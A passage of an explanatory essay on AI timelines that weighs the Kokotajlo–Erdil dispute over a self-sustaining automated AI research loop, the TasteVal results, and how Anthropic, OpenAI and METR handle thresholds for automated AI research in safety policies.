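Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over whether better software alone can sustain a feedback loop in which automated researchers improve AI and the improved AI does research faster. The loop would have to continue for a long time on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate the whole research process in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident in the loop, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

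A small difference in assumptions can separate these views. Suppose the first doubling of the AI researchers' speed takes a year and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. These figures are invented, but the last two rows of the table use Tadepalli's formula.

| Assumption | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are never a limit | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 years |
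| The number of chips is fixed | 12 months | 12.3 months | 12.6 months | 11 years |
| Chips are fixed, but each doubling also makes every experiment 1.5 times as useful | 12 months | 10.2 months | 8.7 months | 5.4 years |

Progress accelerates in the first case and slows slightly in the second. In the third, choosing better experiments partly makes up for the shortage of chips, which is why TasteVal matters so much to this dispute. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into a forecasting model from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, the estimated chance of a self-sustaining loop driven by research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that a trend from single-chip tasks holds for research with many thousands of chips.

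Erdil is not especially sceptical about what models will be able to do, and expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online game shop, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Neither would settle the disagreement, because both could happen with or without a feedback loop. A better sign of such a loop would be research that kept accelerating at a company whose chip supply was no longer growing at an increasing rate.

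### Could automated research supply the missing faculties?

Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates. Patel expects the same of their weakness at learning on the job. This expectation is probably the least certain part of the argument. Patel compares the coming progress to the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6. But that much progress has already happened once, and it made models better at nearly everything without producing one that learns a job as a person does. The same amount of progress again might not produce one either.

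The gap may also be hard to search for. An automated researcher can test a change to pretraining in hours by checking the loss. But it may have to wait six months to find out whether a system keeps improving through six months of work, or rely on a shorter test such as Asawa and colleagues', which could fail to detect that a system stops improving in its second month.

Some sceptics think models lack the ability to have new ideas at all. One side of the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* treats the ability to gain ideas that are truly one's own as what people are asking about when they ask whether AGI is near. TasteVal offers some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' solutions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, and found no structural component that was new to the literature. But the experts didn't invent anything by this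 standard either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a known component. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent the next transformer, so the result mainly shows that ordinary research doesn't need inventions.

Whether lifelong learning needs a new kind of learner is unclear. Researchers already have many methods that partly work, such as distillation and small added sets of weights, and combining them well would suit an automated researcher that is tireless and has broad knowledge. But if Byrnes is right that real continual learning takes a different kind of learner, improving today's methods may never produce it. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, told Patel that the crucial question is how far today's combination of a transformer and reinforcement learning is from the best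 learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, an automated researcher has a great deal to discover, but it may have to abandon the methods it is best at improving.

A forecaster can therefore believe that AI will soon automate most AI research and still doubt that AGI will follow within a year. Predicting AGI soon without the automation of AI research is much harder to defend, because a system that matched people at every mental task could do research too.

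### Thresholds in safety policies

In their safety policies, AI companies set thresholds for particular capabilities rather than waiting for AGI, since a system could be dangerous in one field while failing at many ordinary jobs. Jaffe and Sherburn note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as a capability to track.

Anthropic's threshold, as Cotra describes it, has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automation caused the increase, rather than more computation or some other input. A system could meet both conditions without any memory of past conversations or experience of the physical world.

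It was hard to tell when Anthropic had crossed this line. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company's public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

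At the start of November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing and declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. The policy's wording allows this, because expecting a doubled pace is enough. It makes sense for a safety rule to apply before the danger arrives, but the declaration is therefore partly a forecast by people with access to unreleased models, and treating it as a measurement would give it too much weight.

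In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a common yardstick for safety standards across companies. Pretraining loss is closer to a measure of general ability than a threshold for one capability is. Anthropic replied that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A company could then stay below the limit and still make a leap like the one from GPT-4o to o3.
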